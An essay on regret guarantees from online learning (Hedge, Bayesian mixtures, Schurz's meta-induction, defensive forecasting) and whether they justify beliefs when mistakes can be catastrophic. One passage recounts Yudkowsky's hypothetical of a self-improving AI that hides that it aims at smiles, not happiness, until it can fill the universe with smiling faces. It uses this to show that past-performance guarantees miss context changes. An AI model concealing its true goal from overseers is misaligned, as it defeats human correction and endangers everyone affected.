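# Bounded regret and unbounded harm: whether a regret guarantee justifies beliefs when mistakes can be catastrophic

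## What a regret guarantee says

A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse a method of making predictions or choosing actions can do than the best of a stated set of alternatives, whatever sequence of events occurs. Most of these theorems come from online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies predictors that commit to a prediction each round and see the result before the next. Information theorists study a closely related problem in data compression, where the corresponding quantity is the number of extra bits a compressor uses because the source is not known in advance. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, treat the two as one subject.

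The theorems matter outside computer science because they assume nothing about the future. Justifications for trusting one way of forming beliefs over another usually assume that the future will resemble the past, and philosophers since Hume have looked for a non-circular proof of that assumption without agreeing on one. A regret guarantee doesn't need the assumption, so it looks like an unusual kind of justification. Whatever happens, a person who follows the method will not have done much worse than the best alternative on the list. But some false beliefs cause a bridge to collapse or an epidemic to spread, and a shortfall that is small on average may not be reassuring in those cases. Whether the guarantee still justifies beliefs there depends on exactly what the theorems prove.

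### Loss, comparison class and regret

The setting is a repeated game. In each round a learner (a person, a program or a rule on paper) makes a prediction or picks an action. The outcome then appears, and a fixed formula turns the pair into a number, the loss, which measures how badly that round went. For a yes-or-no forecast the simplest loss is 0 for a correct call and 1 for a wrong one. Alongside the learner stands a comparison class: a set of hypotheses, experts or policies whose losses on the same rounds one can also add up. An "expert" in this sense need not be expert at anything. It may be a weather model, or the constant instruction to answer "no". Regret after T rounds is then

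regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best member of the comparison class),

where "best" normally means best in hindsight, with the whole record on the table. A regret guarantee is a proven upper limit on this difference for every sequence of events the theorem covers.

Regret compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis in its class, because the total number of mistakes can't always be usefully limited. Wu and colleagues start from a case where it can, in which one hypothesis is never wrong. The learner follows the majority vote of the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far and discards any that err. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses are removed, so with 1,000 hypotheses the learner makes at most nine mistakes. If even the best hypothesis errs once, however, the procedure discards it permanently and the guarantee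 no longer holds. When no hypothesis is perfect, all of them may do badly, and there is then no useful limit on the learner's total mistakes, but it is still possible to limit how many more it makes than the best hypothesis.

Regret alone doesn't show how well anyone did. If ten forecasters are each wrong on 900 days out of 1,000, a learner with zero regret against them is also wrong on 900 days. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives an example in which every action has a loss of 0 or 1, decided by the toss of a fair coin. Every strategy then has an expected loss of T/2 over T rounds, so its regret against the action with the lowest expected loss is exactly zero.

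A guarantee can also mislead us about worlds it doesn't cover. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner with two actions, one of which always has a higher loss. The theorem covers only worlds in which the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken. Suppose a policy takes the worse action as long as the observations strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. In every world the theorem covers, the pattern soon breaks, so the policy's expected regret is negligible over a long horizon. The theorem doesn't cover a world whose observations alternate forever, and there the same policy takes the worse action in every round.

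### The exponential-weights guarantee

A learner trying to keep up with the best expert doesn't know in advance which one that will be. If it always copies the expert with the smallest total loss so far, it can do much worse than the best expert. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give an example with two experts. One loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onward, the expert in the lead always loses a full point in the next round played. Over T rounds, the learner therefore loses about T and each expert loses about T/2, so the learner's regret is about T/2, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

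The remedy is to spread trust among the experts and shift it gradually. The standard method is Hedge, also called exponential weights, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997; the survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes it as a direct generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's earlier weighted-majority algorithm. Every expert starts with weight 1, and after some rounds expert k has the weight

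exp(−η × total loss of k so far),

where η, the learning rate, is a positive number that fixes how sharply the weights react. The learner follows one expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights, so its expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses. For losses between 0 and 1, N experts and T rounds, the expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln N).

The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. One half of the proof puts a lower bound on W. The final sum includes the best expert's weight, so it is at least exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss.

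The other half shows that W must fall if the learner keeps losing. In each round W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). An inequality of Hoeffding's puts this factor at no more than exp(−ηh + η²/8), where h is the learner's expected loss in that round; this is the step that uses the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying over all T rounds, and writing H for the learner's total expected loss, one finds that W is at most N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8). Setting the two limits side by side, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

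H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln N)/η accounts for the regret from not knowing at the start which expert is best, and ηT/8 accounts for the regret from reacting too sharply to what may be noise. Raising the learning rate η reduces the first term and increases the second. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two equal, and their sum is √((T/2) ln N).

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.136 and each term is about 17, so the limit is about 34, or 0.034 a round. If the best expert errs 200 times, the learner can expect at most about 234 errors. At this learning rate, an expert that has fallen 20 points behind the leader keeps about a fifteenth of the leader's weight, which is enough for it to recover if it starts doing better. The limit grows slowly with the number of experts, from 34 with ten to 83 with a million.

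No method could have a much better worst-case guarantee than Hedge. Seldin's coin-tossing actions show this if we now compare the learner with the action that did best in hindsight. Over a long run, the luckiest of N such actions has a loss about √((T/2) ln N) below T/2. Every learner has an expected loss of T/2, so its expected regret is about √((T/2) ln N).

Two of the theorem's conditions are easy to relax. The learning rate above depends on T, but a learner who does not know the horizon can shrink η as the rounds go by. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) uses a result of Chernov and Zhdanov showing that regret then stays below √(T ln N) at every T, which raises the limit in the earlier example from 34 to about 48. The losses can also have some other known maximum B, in which case rescaling them multiplies the limit by B. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper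 Losses* (2025) states a version of the theorem for such losses, with looser constants.

### The Bayesian mixture under log loss

A learner who announces probabilities needs a different loss. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 nats for 0.01, and infinite for zero. Log loss is therefore unbounded, and Wu and colleagues point out that general results for bounded losses do not apply to it directly. Its regret guarantee is nonetheless stronger than Hedge's and has a much shorter proof.

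Let each hypothesis in the class assign a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes, and give each one a positive prior weight so that the weights add up to 1. The mixture's probability for a sequence is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. Its forecast for the next outcome is the probability of the lengthened sequence divided by the probability of the sequence so far, which is the forecast one gets by updating the weights with Bayes's rule. When one multiplies these forecasts together the intermediate terms cancel, so the mixture's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The proof, which *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out in an appendix, then takes two lines. For a hypothesis h of prior weight w and any sequence x,

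P_mix(x) ≥ w × P_h(x), because the other terms in the average cannot be negative;

−ln P_mix(x) ≤ −ln P_h(x) + ln(1/w), taking logarithms and changing signs.

Regret to h is thus at most ln(1/w). If h has a prior weight of 1/1,000, total regret is at most 6.9 nats, however many rounds there are. Equivalently, the mixture assigns the actual outcomes at least a thousandth of the probability that h assigned them. The bound doesn't assume that h is true, that the outcomes are random, or that the early rounds resemble the later ones.

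The comparison class may even be infinite, as long as one can list its members. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) notes that the limit on regret is then a constant that depends on the hypothesis but not on time. If the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the limit for the hundredth hypothesis is about 69 nats. The limits keep growing down the list, so no single finite limit holds for every hypothesis.

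De Rooij and colleagues observe that when Hedge is run on log losses with a learning rate of 1, its weights are exactly the Bayesian posterior probabilities, which the mixture also uses as weights. The mixture has smaller regret because it averages the forecasts instead of picking one at random. For example, if two equally weighted hypotheses give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the event happens, the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 nats, while picking one of the two at random gives an average loss of 1.20. Wu and colleagues prove that averaging has the same advantage under other losses with enough curvature. One such loss is the Brier score, a squared-error measure of probability forecasts. Under this score, a learner can start N hypotheses at equal weights, update the weights after every round as Hedge does with a learning rate of ¼, and announce the weighted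 average of their forecasts. The learner's regret is then at most 4 ln N, however long the game lasts.

### Bounded regret and vanishing average regret

The two guarantees have different shapes, as their limits show when the number of rounds grows.

| Rounds | Hedge, 10 experts: total | Hedge: per round | Mixture, prior weight 1/1,000: total (nats) | Mixture: per round (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
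| 100 | 10.7 | 0.107 | 6.9 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 33.9 | 0.034 | 6.9 | 0.0069 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 | 6.9 | 0.00069 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.0011 | 6.9 | 0.0000069 |

The mixture has bounded regret, meaning that its total regret never exceeds a fixed number. Hedge has only vanishing average regret, since its regret per round tends to zero but the total may grow without limit. Learning theorists call both methods "no-regret", because the term requires only that total regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, which is the definition in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024).

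A better algorithm would not keep regret bounded in general. De Rooij and colleagues note that any algorithm has regret of at least the order of √T against the worst sequences of losses between 0 and 1. Regret can stay bounded on easier data. When the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and one expert is better than the rest on average, the leading expert almost surely changes only finitely many times, so even simply copying the leader eventually stops adding regret.

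"Regret" also names an emotion, but a learner can have large regret in the sense used here without feeling anything. In economics, regret theory describes how people choose under risk when they care how an outcome compares with what the option they rejected would have brought. Savage's minimax-regret rule applies to a single decision. It compares each option with the best available option in every possible state of the world, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

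### The bounded-regret principle and its four assumptions

A theorem about regret is a mathematical result, so drawing a conclusion about justified belief from it requires the further claim that a method of forming beliefs is justified if it comes with a regret guarantee. "Bounded-regret principle" is our term for this claim, not an established one. Despite its name, the principle covers both kinds of guarantee, because people who find such theorems persuasive seldom require total regret to stay finite.

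*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) keeps the formal guarantees of a forecasting algorithm strictly separate from any assumption that the past is a guide to the future. In one of its examples, a forecaster predicts a string of zeros and ones, and the average of its predictions must match the actual share of ones. Repeating the previous digit is enough, because after T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T for any string. But if the string alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and the forecaster opens with 0, every prediction after the first is wrong. Nobody should rely on these predictions, even though they pass the test almost perfectly. The score in this example is not regret, but the same question applies to any regret guarantee: whether the loss it limits is worth caring about.

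An essay co-written by Clifton argues more broadly that appeals to good performance either count a very wide range of beliefs as rational or give special status to an objective that, without substantive further assumptions, has nothing to do with the believer's own final goals. A defender of the principle can fairly answer that those assumptions are made in choosing the loss function and the comparison class. But then a regret guarantee justifies a method only relative to those choices, which the theorem does not itself justify.

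Even for someone content with the loss and the class, the step from theorem to justification leans on four assumptions about the situation.

1. Losses have a known ceiling. If a single mistake can cost a million instead of 1, the limit of 34 in the Hedge example becomes 34 million. The mixture escapes this only because it counts inaccuracy in nats. Once somebody acts on its forecasts and pays in another currency, the requirement returns: Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, allows losses of any structure for a Bayesian who acts on a mixture, so long as they are bounded.

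2. There are many rounds. With ten experts and one round the Hedge limit is 1.07, which is more than the learner could lose by any method at all. After ten rounds it is still 0.34 a round.

3. The learner sees how it did. Hedge in fact needs more than that, because it updates on the losses of experts the learner did not follow. Seldin contrasts an investor, who can look up the price of every stock the next day, with a doctor, who observes only the effect of the treatment the patient received. Learners in the doctor's position must spend some rounds trying options that look inferior. A learner who never finds out what happened has nothing to update on.

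4. The learner's choices do not close off its future. Both proofs compare the learner with its rivals on the rounds the learner actually met. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) remarks that regret is a much clearer benchmark when the losses do not respond to what the learner does. If they do respond, an expert's record on those rounds no longer shows what would have happened to someone who followed that expert from the start, and external regret comes apart from policy regret. In Seldin's medical example, treating one patient leaves the next patient as he was, whereas successive treatments of the same patient each change the condition that the following one has to deal with.

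## The case for judging beliefs by their regret

The case for the bounded-regret principle rests on three premises, which philosophers and computer scientists have mostly defended separately.

1. Nobody can justify a prior, or any other starting assumption about which worlds are likely, without arguing in a circle.
2. A regret guarantee does not depend on any assumption about which hypothesis is true.
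3. It is reasonable to use a method that cannot do much worse than any of its rivals.

If all three hold, people who form their beliefs by such a method have a justification that Hume's argument leaves standing.

### Priors and circularity

The obvious argument for trusting induction, that it has worked so far, is itself inductive. Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1957 that a counter-inductivist, who expects the future to be unlike the past, can likewise argue that counter-induction is about to succeed because it has always failed.

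If the assumption is written into a Bayesian prior, the prior then needs to be justified. Under some priors, evidence never changes predictions about what comes next, which undermines the reply Bayesians often give, that enough evidence brings people with different priors into agreement. Suppose someone thinks every possible sequence of black and white ravens is equally likely. A run of 1,001 black ravens then has half the probability of a run of 1,000, so after seeing 1,000 black ravens, this person still thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. This prior is coherent, so arguments that beliefs must be coherent don't rule it out.

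Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, traces the difficulty to a trilemma usually credited to Agrippa the Sceptic. A chain of reasons stops at something unsupported, runs in a circle or never ends. Foundationalists accept that some chains stop, and those who think belief in the regularity of nature needs no further reason will reject the premise. But their answer doesn't help people who doubt that nature is regular, and those are the people for whom a regret theorem would be useful.

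### What the guarantee assumes

The prior weights in a Bayesian mixture only set the limit on regret against each hypothesis, so choosing them doesn't require assuming which hypothesis is true. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, regret is at most 2.3 nats against each. If a learner instead gives a favourite the weight 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the limit drops to 0.09 nats against the favourite and rises to 4.6 against the rest. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, recommends equal weights for a finite pool because they give the strongest guarantee that holds whichever method turns out best.

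So the premise is correct about relative performance, but concluding that one's forecasts will be good requires a further assumption. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2014) pairs this assumption with a guarantee: if at least one model in the class has an error below some level, the learner's error will be below that level plus the regret. The assumption that such a model exists is a claim about the world, and no theorem establishes it.

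### From small regret to reasonable use

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which requires a method to do about as well as the available alternatives rather than to succeed. Feldbacher-Escamilla explicitly proposes this standard as an account of justification. Sterkenburg argues that the standard is more than practical advice, because a method that succeeds whenever success is possible has an epistemic merit, provided that the loss measures something of epistemic value.

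Long-run success is too weak a standard, though. Sterkenburg notes that one can replace an optimal method's predictions up to today with any others, and the method will still be optimal in the long run. If long-run optimality justified predictions, it would justify every possible prediction about tomorrow.

Limits that hold after a stated number of rounds are more demanding, but they still allow the same manoeuvre on a smaller scale. Over a million rounds with ten experts, the Hedge limit is 1,073. If a forecaster follows Hedge except on any fifty of those rounds, where its forecasts are arbitrary, its regret is still at most 1,123. The guarantee therefore constrains the million forecasts taken together but places almost no constraint on any fifty of them. So the premise is plausible for a long-running policy of prediction, but much less plausible for a particular belief that somebody is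 about to act on.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, has worked out the fullest version of the argument. He builds on Hans Reichenbach, who in the 1930s gave up trying to prove that induction will succeed and argued instead that it will succeed if any method does. Reichenbach's rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If a long-run frequency exists, the estimates converge on it. Reichenbach thought that if none exists, no method could succeed, but this is wrong. In a sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, the share of 1s never converges, yet anyone who notices the pattern can predict every digit.

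Schurz's remedy, which he calls meta-induction, is to apply induction to prediction methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist has a pool of "accessible" methods, whose current predictions and past records are both available. The pool may include weather models, rules of thumb and a self-declared clairvoyant. In each round, the meta-inductivist gives every method an exponential weight based on its record and announces the weighted average of their predictions.

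The theorem requires predictions, outcomes and losses that all lie between 0 and 1. The loss must also be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. Then for every sequence of events and every pool of m methods, after n rounds,

(meta-inductivist's average loss) − (lowest average loss in the pool) ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, the bound is 0.27 after 100 rounds, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.0085 after 100,000. The guarantee holds in worlds with real clairvoyants and in worlds where some methods in the pool are designed to mislead the meta-inductivist.

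Convexity matters because no method can have such a guarantee if every prediction must be yes or no. If the pool contains "always 0" and "always 1", some sequence of events will make a yes-or-no meta-inductivist wrong in every round, while one of the two constant methods is right at least half the time. A forecaster who may announce 0.5 loses only half a point a round under absolute error, whatever happens. Hedge solves the same problem by choosing at random, but this works only if events are independent of the random draw. Schurz doesn't rely on it because he doesn't want to assume that independence in a reply to Hume. For yes-or-no predictions, he imagines a group of meta-inductivists who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. The guarantee then holds approximately for the group's average, but an individual member may still do badly.

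Ordinary induction enters the argument only at this point, with the observation that scientific methods have so far predicted better than astrology or divination. A meta-inductivist therefore now gives them most of the weight. Schurz claims that this is no longer circular, because the justification of meta-induction comes from mathematics, not experience.

Sterkenburg thinks much of the argument succeeds, with two qualifications. First, the method with the largest weight doesn't necessarily decide the prediction. At the learning rate used for Hedge over 1,000 rounds, a method 20 points ahead of each of nine rivals holds about 63 per cent of the weight, so the nine together can still change the average substantially. With a 50-point lead it holds 99 per cent. The argument therefore requires science to have been far more successful than its competitors, which is a strong empirical claim. Second,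 the argument supports following science *for now*, because the meta-inductivist will switch to a rival if it starts to predict better.

Henderson argues that the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction needs an untenable approximation condition. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that a weaker condition is enough.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which concern how well learning algorithms generalise to unseen cases, pose a more general challenge. Loosely, for any two algorithms, as many priors favour the first as favour the second. Schurz thinks these theorems tacitly depend on a uniform prior. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies this, though he adds that there are also many "free lunch" theorems.

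Such results are compatible with a regret guarantee, as a simple case shows. Under absolute error, every forecaster loses an average of exactly half a point a round across all possible binary strings, because a forecast of p loses p on half of the continuations and 1 − p on the other half. Meta-induction and copying the current leader therefore tie on average, but they differ in how far they can fall behind the best method in the pool, and copying the leader can fall very far behind. Someone who cares only about the average over all conceivable worlds, each counted equally, has no reason to want a regret guarantee, so the argument for one requires a preference for avoiding large shortfalls.

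### Pools that grow

Schurz's original theorem covers finite pools. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that an optimal method does not always exist for infinite pools. A simple example is a pool containing every infinite string of binary digits, each treated as a method that predicts its own digits regardless of what has happened. Whatever occurs, some method in the pool will have been right every time. If a fair coin decides the outcomes, the learner loses half a point a round on average, so its regret grows at the same rate.

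Human beings only ever have finitely many methods to compare, but they keep inventing new ones. In a second article, Sterkenburg argues that the justification therefore requires a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods. Without one, the meta-inductivist has a guarantee only against older methods.

Schurz's reply to both critics, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow indefinitely, as long as the number of methods grows less than exponentially. This condition is consistent with the limit for finite pools, which depends on ln m divided by n, where m is the number of methods and n the number of rounds. If there are n² methods by round n, this ratio is 0.014 after 1,000 rounds and keeps shrinking, but if the pool doubles every round, it stays at 0.69. The article also covers infinite pools in which the methods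 can be grouped by their predictions and the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Schurz uses a further extension, which covers sequences of methods, to address a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. The puzzle involves a method that predicts as induction does until some future date and predicts the opposite afterwards. Its record today is exactly as good as induction's, so past success gives no reason to prefer either. Schurz answers that a meta-inductivist who tracks a finite set of basic methods can keep up with every way of switching among them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

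These results answer Arnold's objection for a wide range of pools, though not for the pool of all binary strings, where no reply is possible. The Goodman case also shows that if the world changes on some date, the meta-inductivist's loss from adjusting becomes small when averaged over many rounds, but the forecast for the date itself may still be completely wrong.

### Steinhardt and the problem of changed circumstances

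Steinhardt's essay uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, to argue against the belief that non-Bayesian statistics must assume a correct model or independent data. His main counterexample is online learning. Someone who bets on horses after seeing other people's bets can, after relatively few races, do almost as well as the best of a billion others, even if their results are correlated in complicated ways. The Hedge limit on regret supports this claim. With a billion advisers and 1,000 races, it is about 102 points, or a tenth of a point a race.

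Steinhardt also criticises a standard argument for Bayesian methods, the complete class theorem. Roughly, for any non-Bayesian decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. He replies that this doesn't help anyone find a good rule, since many Bayesian rules are terrible, including the one used by the raven-watcher who never learns.

Steinhardt cross-posted the essay to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied in the comments. Yudkowsky regards Bayesianism as a background theory that should explain why non-Bayesian algorithms work, not as a competing set of tools. He asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that maximises smiles. So far, the AI has always produced smiles by making people happy. Once it is intelligent enough, it hides that its goal was never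 happiness, and when it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky called this the Context Change Problem and doubted that any guarantee based on good past behaviour could deal with it.

This example is awkward because a regret theorem remains true in it. One hypothesis is that the machine aims at happiness, and the other is that it aims at smiles. Both predict correctly for 1,000 rounds, and then the happiness hypothesis fails once. A learner who trusted it completely has a regret of 1, far below the limit of 34. The end of the world counts as one wrong answer in this calculation, and the learner has no later round in which to use the correction.

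Steinhardt thought the example was a bad test because so much of it is unspecified, and he expected any agent with roughly human intelligence to cope with changes of context. Another commenter objected that changes of context trip people up all the time. Steinhardt did sketch an answer, in which the learner would have an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. It would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain and otherwise act alone. He conceded that someone would still have to put an upper limit on the regret of its other actions. This matters because Yudkowsky's example has no known limit on how bad an action can be.

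Steinhardt's best point in the exchange is that Bayesians have the same difficulty. With no assumptions, moving a speck of dust might destroy the universe. Even if we assume that the world runs on a computer program of limited length, every such program has a slightly longer version that behaves identically until the present decision and then imposes an enormous penalty. A Bayesian gives the longer program a low prior probability, but Steinhardt thinks this hides the problem more than it solves it. If the extra code takes 20 bits, for example, a prior that halves with every bit makes the longer program about a million times less likely. That isn't reassuring if the penalty is more than a million times larger than anything else at stake.

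### Traders with limited risk

Questions in mathematics have fixed answers, but people often need a probability before they have finished the calculation. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, proposed a standard for such probabilities, the logical induction criterion. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. The price of a share in a mathematical sentence is the probability the reasoner currently gives that sentence, and the share is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices every day, while a separate process keeps proving theorems.

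A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A reasoner meets the criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if its daily running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

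Suppose a trader watches a family of provable sentences. When it finds one priced at 0.8 or less, it buys a share, waits for the proof and then looks for another. It never risks more than 0.8 beyond its winnings, and it gains at least 0.2 each time. If such bargains kept appearing, its profit would grow without limit, so under the criterion they must run out. If C is the most the trader can ever make, it finds at most 5C of them. (Strictly, a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so this one would buy fractions of a share just above 0.8. Without that condition, a trader could defeat any price by switching abruptly from buying to selling, much as an adversary defeats a yes-or-no forecaster.)

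The criterion closely resembles bounded regret. The mixture's disadvantage against each hypothesis never exceeds a fixed number, and in a market that meets the criterion, each limited-risk trader's profit is also bounded. But profit differs from regret because a trader can choose its bets and need not have an opinion about every sentence, so it has no total loss to compare with the reasoner's. The criterion also concerns only the infinite long run and doesn't specify how much a trader can gain by a given day. Finally, the definition limits only the trader's risk, and a person who relies on one of the prices to build a bridge may lose far more than the price of a share.

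### What a defensive forecaster commits to

Perdomo and Recht explain defensive forecasting, a family of algorithms that produce regret guarantees by correcting past errors. The technique comes from Vovk, Takemura and Shafer. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster adds up its earlier errors, giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one. The resemblance can depend on the forecast p being considered, so the sum is a function S(p), which is positive where earlier forecasts in similar cases were too low. If S(1) is zero or more, the forecaster announces 1. If S(0) is zero or less, it announces 0. Otherwise S crosses zero at some p between 0 and 1, and the forecaster announces that p.

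In all three cases, (outcome − p) × S(p) is zero or negative whether or not the event happens. In the square of the accumulated error, this product is the cross term between the new error and the old ones. It never increases that square, so the accumulated error grows at most in proportion to √T.

A decision-maker can then choose whichever action would be best if the forecast were the true probability. Perdomo and Recht prove that total regret against the best fixed action is at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most that the event can change the loss from any one action. If B is 1,000 units, this limit falls to one unit a round only after eight million rounds. The result also holds only if the event's effect on the loss from the chosen action varies continuously with the forecast. A rule to evacuate a town only when the forecast reaches 1 per cent breaks this condition, because a tiny change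 in the forecast can switch the action.

Someone who relies on such a guarantee commits to a way of scoring forecasts and a baseline for comparison, but not to any view about the next outcome. Perdomo and Recht's discussion of quantiles shows how badly a score can be chosen. Suppose a river authority wants a daily figure that the water will stay below on 90 per cent of days. A forecaster can name an impossibly high level on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth, and so achieve the required 90 per cent without any information about the river. Requiring the right percentage within particular groups of days as well can exclude this trick, but somebody has to decide which groups matter.

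### When all four assumptions hold

The argument is strongest in a case like that of a baker who decides every morning how many loaves to make and has ten methods of forecasting demand. Unsold loaves and missed sales never cost more than £100 a day, and the baker will be in business for 1,000 days. The baker can work out what each method would have cost by counting all the customers, including those who leave with nothing. Today's batch has no effect on tomorrow's demand.

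If the baker averages the ten recommendations using exponential weights, the total cost is at most about £3,400 more than that of the best single method, or £3.40 a day. This holds for any pattern of demand, and the baker doesn't need a theory of why people buy bread. Following one of the ten methods instead would save at most about £3.40 a day on average, and only if the baker picked the right one. No single morning can be ruinous either, because none costs more than £100.

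In these conditions the bounded-regret principle is right that combining the methods is a reasonable policy for the baker, and the reason isn't circular. But the principle gives the baker no grounds for thinking that tomorrow's forecast is accurate, or that any of the ten methods is good. If the best method loses £60 a day, the baker may lose £63.40.

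## Small errors of belief and large harms

The baker's regret was measured in pounds, so limiting it also limited how much money the baker could lose by not knowing the best method. Most regret guarantees for beliefs limit inaccuracy instead, and acting on a slightly inaccurate probability can lead to very large losses.

### Two scores for one wrong forecast

Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of 0.001 to a device failing, and it fails. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer's score is 0.999², or about 0.998, and the worst possible score for a single forecast is 1. The log loss is 6.9 nats, and log loss has no maximum. If the engineer had said one in a million, the Brier score would be only 0.002 worse, but the log loss would double to 13.8 nats.

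The difference persists over many forecasts. Suppose one device in 1,000 fails and a forecaster keeps saying one in a million. After 10,000 devices, the forecaster's expected loss exceeds that of someone who says 0.001 by 0.01 on the Brier score and by 59 nats on log loss. The Brier guarantee from Wu and colleagues, 4 ln N, allows a regret of 9.2 with ten hypotheses. Their version of the score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles it. Even so, a forecaster could underestimate the risk a thousandfold for more than four million devices before expected regret reached that limit.

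Log loss therefore penalises overconfidence much more heavily, but neither formula contains a term for the stakes. The engineer gets the same score whether the device is a toaster or a valve in a chemical plant. Philosophers who study accuracy usually leave the stakes out deliberately. Epistemic utility theory, the dominant approach, treats accuracy as a kind of utility that increases as a degree of belief gets closer to the truth. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) defends a rival account, on which degrees of belief are accurate insofar as they license true guesses, but she too considers only guesses aimed solely at truth. She also mentions Berker's objection that epistemic utility theory treats rational belief as a gamble in which gains on one bet can compensate for losses on another. The objection also applies to regret guarantees, because they add up scores from different rounds, so a good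 forecast about the toaster can offset a bad one about the valve.

### Accuracy as an average over decisions

Accuracy scores are connected to decisions, as Schervish showed in 1989. His theorem concerns proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to score best by announcing the probabilities they believe. Apart from some technical exceptions, every such rule is a weighted average of the losses from simple decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this to the way a Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of simple waves.

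The device can illustrate the theorem. Running it gains g if it works and loses L if it fails, and leaving it off gains and loses nothing. Someone who minimises expected loss runs it only if the probability of failure is below g/(g + L). Call this threshold c, and suppose that g and L always add up to 1, so that g = c and L = 1 − c. A person who gives failure the probability p will run every device whose threshold is above p, and will lose 1 − c on each one that fails. If all thresholds have the same weight, 2, the total loss from failure is

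∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²,

which is the Brier score. If each threshold instead has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the total is

∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p,

which is log loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the Brier case and leaves the logarithmic one as an exercise. For the engineer's forecast of 0.001, the two totals divide up as follows.

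| Loss from failure, as a multiple of the gain | Part of the Brier score | Part of the log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 0.810 | 2.3 |
| 9 to 99 | 0.170 | 2.3 |
| 99 to 999 | 0.018 | 2.3 |

The most lopsided decisions, where one kind of error is far worse than the other, contribute less than 2 per cent of the Brier score but a third of the log loss. This is why *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes log loss as more sensitive to tail risks. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the weight log loss gives to a decision grows without bound as the decision threshold approaches 0 or 1.

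However, the formula sets the weights without regard to anyone's actual circumstances. The calculation also fixes g + L at 1, so it covers every ratio of gain to loss but only one level of stakes. A hospital that knows which ratios matter can choose its own weights, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends for models that predict clinical risk. But this changes the score, and a regret guarantee proved for the ordinary Brier score may not hold for the new one.

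The choice of score can change which forecaster looks better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) remarks that this is not uncommon in practice, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which the forecaster with the better Brier score is worse for the person who relies on the forecasts. With 1,000 events, half of which happen, one forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is right 80 per cent of the time, both when the event happens and when it doesn't. A second always says 0.5. The first is more accurate, with a total Brier score of 200 against the second's 250.

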